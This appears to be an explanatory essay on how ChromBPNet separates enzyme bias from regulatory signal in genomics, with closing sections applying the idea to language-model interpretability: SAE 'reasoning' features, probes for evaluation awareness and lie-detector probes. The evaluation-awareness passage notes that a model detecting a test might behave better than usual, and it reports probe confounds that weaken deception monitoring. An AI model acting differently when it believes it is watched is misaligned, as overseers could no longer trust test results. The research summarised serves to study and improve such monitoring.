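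After correction, footprint depth still varied widely between motifs, from deep at CTCF to shallow at NFYB, and the depths in the two assays correlated at 0.98. So the correction did not reduce the distance between the assays simply by flattening every profile, which would also have made them agree. DNase-seq footprints remained deeper and narrower than ATAC-seq footprints, at 25 to 35 bases wide against 35 to 40. Pampari and colleagues attribute this partly to DNase-I being the smaller enzyme, so a perfect correction should not bring the distance to zero.

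This kind of agreement between the ATAC-seq and DNase-seq models is better evidence than a clean motif list because it does not depend on anyone recognising what bias looks like. The two models were trained separately, each with a bias model for its own enzyme, and training did not push their predictions to match. Any Tn5 preferences left in the ATAC-seq model would be absent from the DNase-seq model and would make the profiles differ. The profiles would also differ if only one of the bias models had absorbed a piece of biology, which a motif list could easily miss.

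The test cannot detect errors that the two models share. If both bias models had learned part of CTCF's footprint, both corrected profiles would lack that part and still agree. Text has no obvious equivalent of a second enzyme, so a similar check on a language model would need another source of independent evidence.

### Comparison with older correction tools

Bias correction predates ChromBPNet. *ATAC-seq footprinting unravels kinetics of transcription factor binding during zygotic genome activation* (Bentsen, Goymann and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool called TOBIAS. It estimates Tn5's preferences from pairs of letters, calculates how many cuts those preferences would produce at each base, and subtracts these from the measured cuts. Li and colleagues built HINT-ATAC, which estimates the preferences from eight-letter sequences and learns which positions in a sequence depend on one another.

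TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC had both done well in their developers' tests, which used ChIP-seq to establish where transcription factors bind. TOBIAS raised the share of factors with a measurable footprint from about 20% to 59%. HINT-ATAC's correction improved binding-site prediction for 29 of 32 factors and made almost no difference for the other three.

Pampari and colleagues tested whether a neural network could still learn the enzyme's preferences after these corrections. They trained the enlarged BPNet, without a bias model, on GM12878 data that one of the tools had corrected. Tn5 patterns remained in the predictions, attributions and marginal footprints. Corrected DNase-seq data gave a similar result.

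The comparison was somewhat unfair to TOBIAS. Its subtraction can leave a base with a negative number of cuts, which BPNet's profile error cannot handle, so Pampari and colleagues had to transform the corrected data before training. In a fairer version, they kept ChromBPNet's design and replaced only the bias model with TOBIAS's estimates, after fitting a small filter to them. This left more enzyme bias in the results than a bias model with just one filter did. One filter was not enough either, perhaps because it could not capture the several variants of Tn5's motif that the full bias model had learned.

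The two sets of results are compatible. Averaging over thousands of sites can reveal a footprint even if some bias remains. But the remaining bias is much the same wherever the same DNA letters occur, so a network trained on tens of thousands of peaks has plenty of examples to learn it from.

ChromBPNet also needs fewer reads than traditional footprinting, which often takes more than 100 million to find footprints reliably at individual sites. Pampari and colleagues cut a GM12878 dataset of 572 million reads down to as few as 5 million and trained a new model at each size, using the same HepG2 bias model each time. At 25 million reads, the measured profiles had a median distance of 0.7 from the full data, while the predicted profiles had a median distance of 0.156 from those of the full-depth model. Below that size, the models began to lose the rarer motifs. Because the bias model stayed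 the same, the comparison shows how stable the predictions are but not whether the bias correction is right.

In another comparison, ChromBPNet's advantage was very large but had little to do with bias. At CTCF sites in HepG2, Pampari and colleagues compared ChromBPNet's attributions and TOBIAS's footprint scores with the attributions of a BPNet trained on CTCF ChIP-seq data. The correlation was above 0.89 for ChromBPNet and 0.2 for TOBIAS. The main comparison used attributions for the counts output, which bias correction hardly changes, so it mostly demonstrates the value of learning from sequence.

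### Attribution for each output position

McAnany and colleagues drew the grids for the fruit-fly enhancer using a method called pairwise influence by sequence attribution, or PISA. For each output base j, PISA divides the model's logit at that base among the input letters using DeepSHAP, a method closely related to DeepLIFT. Each score P<sub>i→j</sub> is the contribution of the letter at position i to the prediction at position j.

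They drew one grid for the combined model and one for each of its parts. The bias model's grid contains only the diagonal band, and the residual model's grid contains only the stripes from the Zelda motifs. The combined grid has both, as expected, because the two models' logits add up and so do scores of this kind. The band's absence from the residual model's grid is the informative result, because additivity doesn't guarantee it.

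They also measured the band by averaging the scores at each distance Δ from the diagonal:

BAT(Δ) = mean over i of P<sub>i→i+Δ</sub>

The name is short for "base attribution total". In the combined and bias models, this average has a tall spike within about 10 bases of the diagonal, but the residual model has no spike there.

Some effects close to the diagonal are not bias. In the same enhancer, a run of alternating C and A lowers the predicted cuts over about 50 bases and raises them slightly on either side. These effects cancel in the total, so they don't appear in the counts attributions. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 such repeats with random letters in the model's input, the dips flattened and the totals barely changed. The bias model had learned a similar repeat as part of Tn5's preferences, but the residual model still kept this short-range pattern, so the correction did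 not remove every local effect. McAnany and colleagues have since used PISA to build a bias model for MNase-seq, where the bias is harder to isolate.

### Recovering hidden letters from a prediction

Cakmakci and Li also applied their letter-recovery test to ChromBPNet. Their networks used the profile and any letters still visible to fill in the hidden letters of 1,000-base stretches. A random guess is right 25% of the time.

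They compared measured ATAC-seq profiles from GM12878 with predictions from several models. One was AlphaGenome, which, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), takes in a million bases of DNA and predicts thousands of kinds of measurement. Another was a BPNet with the same architecture as ChromBPNet's residual model but no bias model beside it. The accuracies on held-out peaks were approximately:

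| Profile given to the network | All letters hidden | 10–20% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 45% |
| Measured ATAC-seq | 50% | 68% |
| Predicted by BPNet or AlphaGenome | 68–72% | 99% or more |

When most of the DNA was visible, the BPNet and AlphaGenome profiles revealed nearly every missing letter. Profiles from ChromBPNet's bias model for the same peaks revealed about as much. ChromBPNet's corrected profiles revealed much less and came closer to the measured data, in both GM12878 and K562. The frozen bias model is the most likely reason for the difference, because the uncorrected BPNet had the same architecture as the residual model and a closely matched training setup.

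This fits the idea that the bias model had taken over predicting the base-by-base pattern of the cuts. In further tests, Cakmakci and Li found that the revealing structure was concentrated at fine scales, and windows of 16 bases contained much of it. Tn5's preferences also act at that scale.

The test does not prove that the corrected profiles are free of bias, or that what remains is biology. Blurring a prediction would also make the letters harder to recover, whatever the blurring removed. The measured profiles are also an imperfect target because they contain Tn5's preferences, which the corrected profiles are supposed to lack. The corrected profiles also resembled the measured ones only in part. Letters were easier to recover from measured profiles in peaks than in background regions, but for ChromBPNet's corrected profiles the accuracy was similar in peaks, background regions and even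 shuffled DNA. Cakmakci and Li interpret the gap only as a difference that their networks can detect.

ChromBPNet's corrected output had the worst fit to the measured profiles of any ATAC-seq model tested. This is expected, because the measured profiles still contain the enzyme bias that the correction removes.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Scoring the combined model avoids that penalty. In K562, ChromBPNet with its bias model attached predicted the measured data about as well as the enlarged BPNet, which had no bias model. Pampari and colleagues' separation of enzyme bias from biology reorganised what the network learned without making its predictions more accurate.

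Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, found much the same with bpAI-TAC, a network that predicts ATAC-seq data for 90 types of mouse immune cell at once. It has separate outputs for the profile and for total accessibility. They trained four versions: one with no bias model, two with bias models based on protein-free DNA (one deep, one shallow), and one with a deep bias model based on pooled cuts from closed regions. All four predicted accessibility about equally well on 32,361 held-out regions.

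They suggest that separate outputs make bias correction less important for accessibility, because the accessibility output can ignore patterns that affect only the profile. The way they measured accuracy may also have contributed. Their main score is the correlation, computed separately for each region, between predictions and measurements across cell types. The DNA and the enzyme are the same in all 90 types, so an enzyme preference that scales a region's total by the same factor in every type would not affect the correlation.

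Training on profiles raised the average correlation for accessibility differences between pairs of cell types to 0.58, from 0.46 for a version trained only on totals. Correcting the profiles for Tn5 bias did little to improve accessibility predictions, but it matters for footprints, which Chandra and colleagues obtained by removing the bias model's contribution. Their footprints were still weaker than ChromBPNet's, and several motifs had no clear dip. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the shared network, the limited number of reads, the data behind the bias models or something else.

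The correction could also matter for predicting the effects of genetic variants, because a one-letter change may alter Tn5's preference for a site as well as a protein's. Pampari and colleagues therefore compared corrected profiles for the two versions of each sequence. They tried to pick out about 500 variants known to affect accessibility from a set of controls about fifty times larger. The change in profile shape worked at least as well as the change in total cuts. A score that combined the two with the region's overall accessibility reached an average precision of 0.54 for the ATAC-seq model and 0.43 for the DNase-seq model, which was trained on far fewer reads. Enformer, a much larger model, reached 0.53 after they recalculated its scores over a narrower window. These models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ChromBPNet's performance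 comes from removing the bias.

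## When can bias and biology not be told apart?

A ChromBPNet model can predict the measured cuts perfectly and still divide them wrongly between the enzyme and the biology. Write the cutting rate at base i as a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>, openness times enzyme preference, and pick any positive function g of the surrounding DNA sequence. Then

a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> = (a<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub>) × (b<sub>i</sub>/g<sub>i</sub>)

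If the bias model has learned b/g instead of b, training pushes the residual model towards ag instead of a, and the pair makes exactly the same predictions as a correct pair would. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The four-base region from earlier, with measured shares of (0.21, 0.42, 0.21, 0.16), has at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Openness | Enzyme preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
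| Something protects bases 3 and 4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Nothing is bound | equal | 0.21, 0.42, 0.21, 0.16 |
| The enzyme has no preferences | 0.21, 0.42, 0.21, 0.16 | equal |

More data of the same kind won't help choose between them. Since g depends only on the sequence, the same sequence produces the same error in every region.

To resolve this ambiguity, ChromBPNet relies on the assumption that background regions are evenly closed. If a is the same at every base there, the cuts depend only on b, and g must be a constant, which disappears when the software rescales the profile. But this determines b only for the kinds of sequence that occur in the background. Using the same b in peaks also requires the enzyme to behave the same way in open chromatin.

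The multiplication is also an assumption. McAnany and colleagues loosen it slightly by fitting a transformation model to the bias model's logits, with an S-shaped curve that can make the bias stronger or weaker. For ATAC-seq, this did not significantly improve on ChromBPNet. That is weak evidence that ChromBPNet already captures the strength of Tn5's preferences, but the curve could not correct a bias model that favoured the wrong sequences.

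### Regulatory signal in the background

Some background regions are not evenly closed, and even a small number of them can badly distort the bias model. Suppose a bound CTCF protein lowers the cutting rate at its motif to 0.25 of the surrounding rate, and one in ten CTCF motifs in the background is bound. If every region had the same number of cuts, the bias model would learn the average, 0.925. The residual model would then learn 0.25/0.925, or 0.27, which is close to the correct value of 0.25.

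But regions where CTCF binds tend to be more open, and the profile error weights each region by its number of cuts. If the regions with bound motifs have ten times as many cuts as the others, they supply just over half of the total. The bias model then learns about 0.61 and the residual model about 0.41, so a fourfold drop in cutting appears in the residual model as less than a 2.5-fold drop. This is a good reason for ChromBPNet to filter the background by total cuts, since the regions with the most cuts distort the bias model most.

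*Bias model training and quality check report*, an automated report from the ChromBPNet software, shows a bias model that seems to have this fault. Most of the motifs from its profile output resemble Tn5's, but one closely matches SPI1, a factor important in immune cells, and others match CTCF. In the counts output, the second most common motif matches SPI1 and its relative SPIB.

The correlation check did not detect the problem. The correlation was 0.19, well above the warning level. Contamination would tend to raise the correlation, because a bias model that has learned what opens chromatin should predict openness better.

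### Protein-free controls

Naked DNA has no bound proteins, so it removes the risk of contamination, but it also changes the setting in which the enzyme works. Pampari and colleagues trained one bias model on naked DNA and another on chromatin background, using regions with matching composition. The naked-DNA model's motifs had more A and T at certain positions. When they used the naked-DNA model to correct GM12878 data, strong G and C patterns contaminated the motifs from the corrected profile, and traces of Tn5's preferences remained in the marginal footprints. Correcting the same data with a chromatin-background model from HepG2, a different cell line, did not cause the G and C contamination.

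The identity above would explain why the contamination was specifically G and C. If naked DNA exaggerates the enzyme's preference for A and T by a factor g, the residual model has to learn 1/g, a preference for G and C, to make the combined prediction right. A biologist could easily mistake this preference for regulation, because open chromatin really is richer in G and C.

*Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* provides contrary evidence. It presents PRINT, a footprinting tool whose bias model is a convolutional network trained on protein-free DNA from bacterial artificial chromosomes, long pieces of DNA grown in bacteria. The correlation between the bias model's predictions and measured Tn5 preferences was 0.94, and 0.92 on DNA extracted from human cells. The paper also reports that the bias model outperformed ChromBPNet's bias correction.

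These correlations show how well the model predicts cuts in protein-free DNA, while Pampari and colleagues looked at what remained after correcting chromatin data. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The two groups also used different naked DNA, so the trouble may have come partly from the dataset Pampari and colleagues used.

If there are data from many cell types, another option is to train the bias model on regions that are open in some types, using only cuts from the types in which each region is closed. Chandra and colleagues did this for one of their bias models, with 90 immune cell types. A closed region has very few cuts in any one type, so they pooled the cuts across types. An advantage they do not discuss is that the bias model trains on the same sequences it will later have to correct, so there is no need to match G and C content between two sets of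 regions. The risk is that a region counted as closed may still be slightly open.

### Borrowing a bias model

A bias model trained on one experiment can be wrong for another even if the training data were clean. The motifs of the HepG2 and GM12878 bias models did not visibly differ, which suggests that Tn5 behaves much the same in different cells. Pampari and colleagues still advise checking a bias model each time it is used on a new experiment, because unknown differences in protocol could make the correction inaccurate.

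Whether a transcription factor shows a clear footprint can depend on the assay. In *Reproducible inference of transcription factor footprints in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq datasets*, only 4 of 20 factors had strong footprints that agreed between the two assays, and most had a clear footprint in only one.

The largest example of borrowing comes from an atlas of human development, *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026). Liu, Jessa and colleagues measured accessibility and gene expression in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs and sorted them into 203 cell types. They trained a single bias model on one cluster of heart cells, with a threshold fraction of 0.4, stricter than the usual starting value of 0.5. After confirming that the model had learned Tn5 motifs and no transcription factor motifs, they used it for every cell type, with five models per type,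 or 1,015 in all.

They later dropped four cell types whose models predicted total cuts poorly and ten whose models had learned mostly simple repetitive motifs, leaving 189.

The same single-cell method, SHARE-seq, produced all the data, so using the heart bias model for other organs was reasonable. But the laboratory processed each organ as a separate batch. If Tn5 behaved a little differently in the liver batch, the heart bias model would leave some bias in every liver model, and that bias would look like a feature of liver cells. Liu and colleagues would probably not have noticed this when they inspected the motifs, because they computed their attributions for the counts output, where enzyme bias hardly shows. For the same reason, such an error should have had little effect on their list of motifs, but it would matter more to anyone who used the atlas models to study footprints.

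A user can check for leftover bias with marginal footprints of Tn5's motifs. According to the *Bias factorized ChromBPNet training and quality check report*, the residual model's profile should stay below 0.003 at every base. This limit is three times the level of a flat profile, which over 1,000 bases is 0.001 per base. The check could still pass if the bias model had learned some biology, because that mistake would not make the residual model respond to Tn5's motifs.

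### When the enzyme and the nucleosome both depend on A and T

MNase-seq maps nucleosomes instead of open chromatin. The enzyme micrococcal nuclease (MNase) digests the DNA between nucleosomes and leaves the DNA wrapped around them largely intact. Researchers then sequence both ends of each surviving fragment and take its midpoint as the centre of a nucleosome, as *Interplay among ATP-Dependent Chromatin Remodelers Determines Chromatin Organisation in Yeast* explains.

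MNase prefers to cut at A and T. *Physical properties of naked DNA influence nucleosome positioning* found that the enzyme's preferences varied up to 200-fold between four-letter sequences on naked yeast DNA. A and T may also affect where nucleosomes form, partly because long runs of A resist bending. ChromBPNet usually learns enzyme bias from closed chromatin, but that is hard to do here because closed chromatin is full of nucleosomes and therefore contains biological signal.

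Chung, Dunkel and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data*, showed that enzyme bias can be mistaken for nucleosome positioning. They digested naked yeast DNA, which has no nucleosomes, with MNase, kept the fragments of about 150 bases, and treated the result as a nucleosome map. Its correlation with a map from living yeast was 0.70, compared with 0.74 for a map of nucleosomes assembled in a test tube. They proposed that fragments rich in G and C are less likely to be cut in the middle, so more of them survive at the right length.

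In the well-studied region between the yeast genes Gal1 and Gal10, an earlier experiment with a different cutting agent found a gap between nucleosomes. The MNase map instead shows a well-positioned nucleosome there, but the same signal appears in the data from naked DNA, which has no nucleosomes.

Chung and colleagues also considered that the nucleosome maps might be accurate. If nucleosomes prefer DNA rich in G and C, and MNase prefers to cut at A and T, naked DNA would resemble even an accurate nucleosome map. Some experiments without MNase had found that nucleosomes prefer G and C, but those nucleosomes were assembled at high salt concentrations, which may themselves favour G and C. A ten-base rhythm in G and C content within the fragments did distinguish both nucleosome maps from the naked DNA, which lacked it.

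Bias and biology can be correlated and still be separable. Dividing by the correct b leaves a, however similar the two are. But the correlation makes mistakes hard to notice, because an A and T pattern in the corrected data could be either leftover bias or real. And b is hard to measure, because it changes with the amount of digestion:

- In fly cells, *Genome-wide profiling of nucleosome sensitivity and chromatin accessibility in Drosophila melanogaster* found that nucleosomal DNA had close to the genome's usual A and T content after light digestion, but much less after heavy digestion.
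- In human cells, *Characterizing the nuclease accessibility of DNA in human cells* found that heavy digestion partly removed nucleosomes from regions rich in A and T, while light digestion did not.

A naked-DNA control therefore has to match the real sample's level of digestion, as the one in *Subtracting the sequence bias from partially digested MNase-seq data* did.

Chemical mapping does not use MNase. In *Chemical map-based prediction of nucleosome positioning using the Bioconductor package nuCpos*, a predictor trained on chemical maps was more accurate than one trained on MNase data. At one locus, the MNase-trained predictor put most nucleosomes in the wrong place, and its scores roughly followed the A and T content.

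### Comparing the two ends of a fragment

McAnany and colleagues extracted the bias directly from the MNase data. They trained a network to predict the left and right ends of the fragments as two separate outputs, then computed PISA scores for both. A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both of its ends equally, while a letter that matters only because MNase tends to cut there should affect just the end next to it.

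Take a letter at position i, close to a fragment's left end at position j. The right end lies Δ bases further on. If N is the letter's effect on the nucleosome and B its effect on the enzyme, then

left-end score = N + B

right-end score = N

and subtracting the second from the first leaves B. If a letter scores 1.5 for the left end and 0.3 for the right, its nucleosome effect is 0.3 and its enzyme effect is 1.2. Near the right end, the subtraction runs the other way.

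To find Δ, they slid one grid of scores across the other until the two matched best, leaving out the areas near the diagonals, where bias was strong. The best shift was 179 bases, close to the average fragment length, and anything from 174 to 184 worked well. After subtracting, they set every score more than 13 bases from the diagonal to zero, since enzyme bias acts only over short distances.

PISA's scores, like DeepLIFT's, add up to the output minus the reference output. Summing the remaining scores at each position therefore gives the bias logits, up to a roughly constant offset that the softmax removes. McAnany and colleagues trained a bias model on the resulting synthetic profile, then trained a residual model in the usual way.

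The correction removed most of the enzyme signal. The existing statistical tool seqOutBias removed less, and a bias model trained on naked DNA removed less still. The uncorrected network found real motifs mixed with many that reflected MNase's preferences. The corrected network found motifs already known to affect nucleosomes, including those of the factors Abf1 and Reb1. It also kept runs of A at 12,791 places in the yeast genome. Someone filtering motifs by appearance might have discarded these runs, because MNase prefers A and T.

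The method depends on biology affecting both ends equally, which is not always true. If a nucleosome has partly unwrapped, a letter might shift only one end, and that shift would look like enzyme bias. McAnany and colleagues tested for this by restricting the analysis to regions with nucleosomes of uniform size, and the bias model performed just as well.

The opposite error seems harder to rule out. A bias that affects both ends equally cancels in the subtraction, so it stays in the signal treated as biology. The mechanism Chung and colleagues proposed would create such a bias, because a cut in the middle of a fragment removes both original ends at once. The corrected model's faint scores across the inside of the fragments may reflect how easily DNA wraps around a nucleosome, as McAnany and colleagues think, but they could also partly reflect this internal cutting.

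McAnany and colleagues also edited the DNA of living yeast to move a nucleosome. It moved roughly as predicted in two of three designs, but not in the third. They measured the results with MNase-seq, but most of the enzyme bias should cancel in the comparison because the edited and unedited strains differed by only a few letters. However, the main design worked by creating an Abf1 site, so it provides little evidence about whether the model has separated the effects of A and T correctly.

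### The same repeat on both sides

The CA repeats in the fruit-fly data appeared in both the bias model and the residual model. McAnany and colleagues treat their presence in both as the result of two distinct effects, Tn5's preference and a real dip in accessibility. Earlier experiments found that such repeats strengthen transcription factor binding and enhancer activity, so a biological role is plausible.

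ChromBPNet compares how strongly the CA repeat affects cutting in the background and in peaks. Suppose that cutting at the repeat falls to a half of the surrounding rate in the background and to a sixth in peaks. The bias model learns the half, and the residual model learns the remaining factor of a third. A rule that removed every motif resembling something in the bias model would have deleted the dip, and one that kept every sequence with a known biological role would have kept Tn5's response to the repeat.

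Any sequence effects that the bias model learns from closed chromatin are counted as Tn5 bias, whatever caused them. If some protein also binds CA repeats in closed chromatin, the bias model learns part of that protein's effect. The usual motif inspection might miss this, since it treats simple repeats in a bias model as harmless.

### Conditions for a successful separation

Anyone who wants to remove a nuisance signal with a frozen nuisance model, in genomics or elsewhere, needs the following:

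1. **A rule for how the two signals combine.** It can be approximate, but if the signals interact in some other way, the main model will learn the interaction along with the signal of interest.
2. **Data in which they come apart.** These can be examples with the nuisance and almost nothing else, like background regions, or paired measurements that share the signal of interest but not the nuisance, like the two ends of a fragment.
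3. **Coverage of the same inputs.** The nuisance model has to train on the kinds of input that it will later correct. Otherwise its predictions for them are guesses, and the main model learns to compensate for the errors.
4. **A nuisance that behaves the same way in both settings.** Naked DNA can fail here even though it contains no regulatory signal at all.
5. **A nuisance model with enough capacity, but no access to the signal of interest.** If it is too weak, some nuisance remains. If its training data contain the signal of interest, it removes that as well, and freezing it makes the mistake permanent.
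6. **A test that does not share the method's assumptions.** A second instrument with a different nuisance can provide one, and so can an experiment that changes the signal of interest while leaving the nuisance alone. Predictive accuracy cannot.

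## What counts as nuisance signal in a language model?

Researchers add Tn5 in the laboratory, so removing its preferences from a prediction takes away nothing that the cell itself does. The nearest equivalents in a language model are token statistics and token position. But the model uses these to predict the next token, so subtracting them may remove part of what the researcher wanted to explain.

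The uncorrected K562 network also used Tn5's preferences, so an explanation of how it made its predictions would have had to include them. Pampari and colleagues could discard them because they were using the network to explain the cell. Researchers who interpret a language model, however, usually want to explain the network itself.

### Text, tool and model

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature that is active when a model reasons its way through a problem, and suspects that the feature really responds to the word "wait". The pattern could come from three places:

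| Source | What might have happened | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text sampled | The reasoning examples contain "wait" and the others don't | Change the text, keep the model and tool |
| The interpretation tool | The SAE represents single words more easily than reasoning | Change the tool, keep the model and text |
| The model's computation | The model itself uses "wait" as a cue | Change the activation and see whether the output changes |

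Patterns that come from the text sample or the tool are the closest match to enzyme bias because, unlike patterns the language model computes with, they can be removed without taking anything away from the model. A single word can mislead through the sample, the tool and the model's computation at once.

### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Several groups have looked for reasoning features by running a model on text with and without reasoning, then picking the features whose activation differs most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features chosen this way respond to reasoning or to particular words.

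Their reasoning text came from two collections of answers with the working written out, one for hard mathematics problems and one for general questions. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

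They kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection). In the 14 main configurations, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the two kinds of text differed by about one standard deviation on average.

Next, for each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them, usually three, into passages from the Pile. Adding so few tokens doesn't turn a passage into reasoning, so a true reasoning feature should hardly respond. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response.

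Across the main configurations, 45% to 90% of features responded with at least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2), and 23% to 66% responded with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8). In two older models from the Gemma 2 family, about half the features responded, but large effects were rare, at 8% or less.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each feature's total activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. Those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of features, depending on the configuration. The two measures don't always agree. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 90% of the features chosen with the mathematics problems responded to inserted tokens, but only 32% got more than half of their activation from their top 30 tokens. A few words can evidently activate a feature that also responds to much else, so a response to inserted tokens doesn't by itself show that a feature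 only detects words.

The apparent strength of the response also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 in real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 in real reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the means.

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. It proposed what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text meant to leave it inactive. One feature responded to sentences that state a purpose and then a first step. It was active in text that planned an explanation of image captioning, but also in directions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a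 temple. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

This result is less decisive than it seems, because few features of any sort might survive the test. Gemini could revise its examples for up to ten rounds, and the search could stop after three successes of each kind. Without a feature that passes, it is hard to tell whether the test is reasonably strict or impossible to pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread reasoning across many of them.

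### A bias in the dictionary

The choice of text explains part of this. Written-out reasoning is full of phrases like "first, I need to", so a search for differences will find features that respond to them. Ma and colleagues also argue that SAE training favours such features because it penalises activating many features at once.

In their simplified model, an activation in reasoning text has two parts:

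h = a v<sub>1</sub> + b g

The vector v<sub>1</sub> is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. An SAE with a standard sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks the coefficient for each direction by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. If g is spread over four directions, a typical coefficient is about 0.5, and half of g's squared size remains. Over 100 directions, a typical coefficient is about 0.1, and only about 1% remains. In that case, the SAE keeps most of the cue and loses nearly all of g, even though both started at the same size and the dictionary contained all the right directions.

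The model assumes, though, that the random part averages to zero, which leaves the cue as the only direction that all reasoning shares. If reasoning also had a shared direction of its own, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The mathematics shows what follows if reasoning has no such direction, but it doesn't test that assumption.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide more direct evidence by changing the SAE while keeping the model and training text the same. A standard SAE reconstructs the activation for each token. Mean-Chunk, one of the paper's SAEs, reconstructs the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens, so no single token has much influence. In a random sample of each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. When the researchers removed the usual verbal cues from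 reasoning text, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the cases where the model backtracked, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

The model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking that the token-level SAEs had mostly failed to capture. In that respect, the SAEs resemble a biased instrument. However, averaging blurs where in the passage the model backtracked.

### Probes that respond to format

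Researchers also look for concepts with probes, which are simple classifiers they train on a model's activations. For example, they use probes to find out whether a model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual. But test questions tend to have a recognizable format, so a probe may detect the format instead of that concept.

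Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting four kinds of prompt. Some came from standard benchmarks and others from real users' chats. She had a language model rewrite users' queries as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual test prompts. A standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and casual chats, learned the format. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

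| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the standard probe was responding more to layout than to style.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the ordinary prompts began as chats from one dataset, ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise the kinds of things people ask there. The first line of a test dialogue may also contain no sign that it belongs to a test. And format is real evidence about the situation, since a person who saw a question with four lettered options would probably guess, usually correctly, that it came from a test.

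Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they asked the models to judge whether a conversation came from a test, the best scored 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about 0.5 because much of their apparent ability had been sensitivity to format.

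On another dataset, however, Nayan and colleagues' probe of the models' activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewording that cut one model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. They also added a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. This changed how often harmful requests succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, up or down, while random directions had no such effect.

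So the direction affects behaviour, but it could still represent format. A paraphrase test is easier to pass than Devbunova's exchange of formats, and if the model relies on format to decide how to behave, changing its representation of format will also change its behaviour.

Probes for lying have a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on cases where the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe scores both "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes scored below 0.4, so they usually ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The eighth scored 0.956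 on this test but 0 on another, in which a character in the prompt believed something false.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on examples where the instructions demanded false answers. It scored a perfect 1.000 on that test, on the brackets test and on a third, where false answers were more likely than true ones. This result supports separating confounded signals through the choice of training data, much as ChromBPNet does with background regions, but the method only covers confounds that someone thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests, yet scored 0.171 when the researchers placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, so some other confound must have affected it.

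Training a probe on better text won't help if the model's own representation depends on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, reordering clauses or translating them, then retrained the probes on the altered statements. In all four model families they tested, the retrained probes still became worse at separating true from false as the wording became less like the model's typical training text.

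Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to surface form. Some of the decline may occur simply because typos and machine translation can make a statement harder to understand. If a model never formed a representation of truth that is independent of wording, subtracting the effect of wording would not recover one.

### Signals that the model uses

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) makes a broader case against discarding features that look uninteresting. Most SAE features are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These dense features are hard to label from the text that activates them, and researchers suspected that SAE training produced them by accident.

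To test whether training produced these dense features by accident, Sun and colleagues removed their directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. If they were an accident, new ones should have appeared, but far fewer dense features did. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflected something in the activations.

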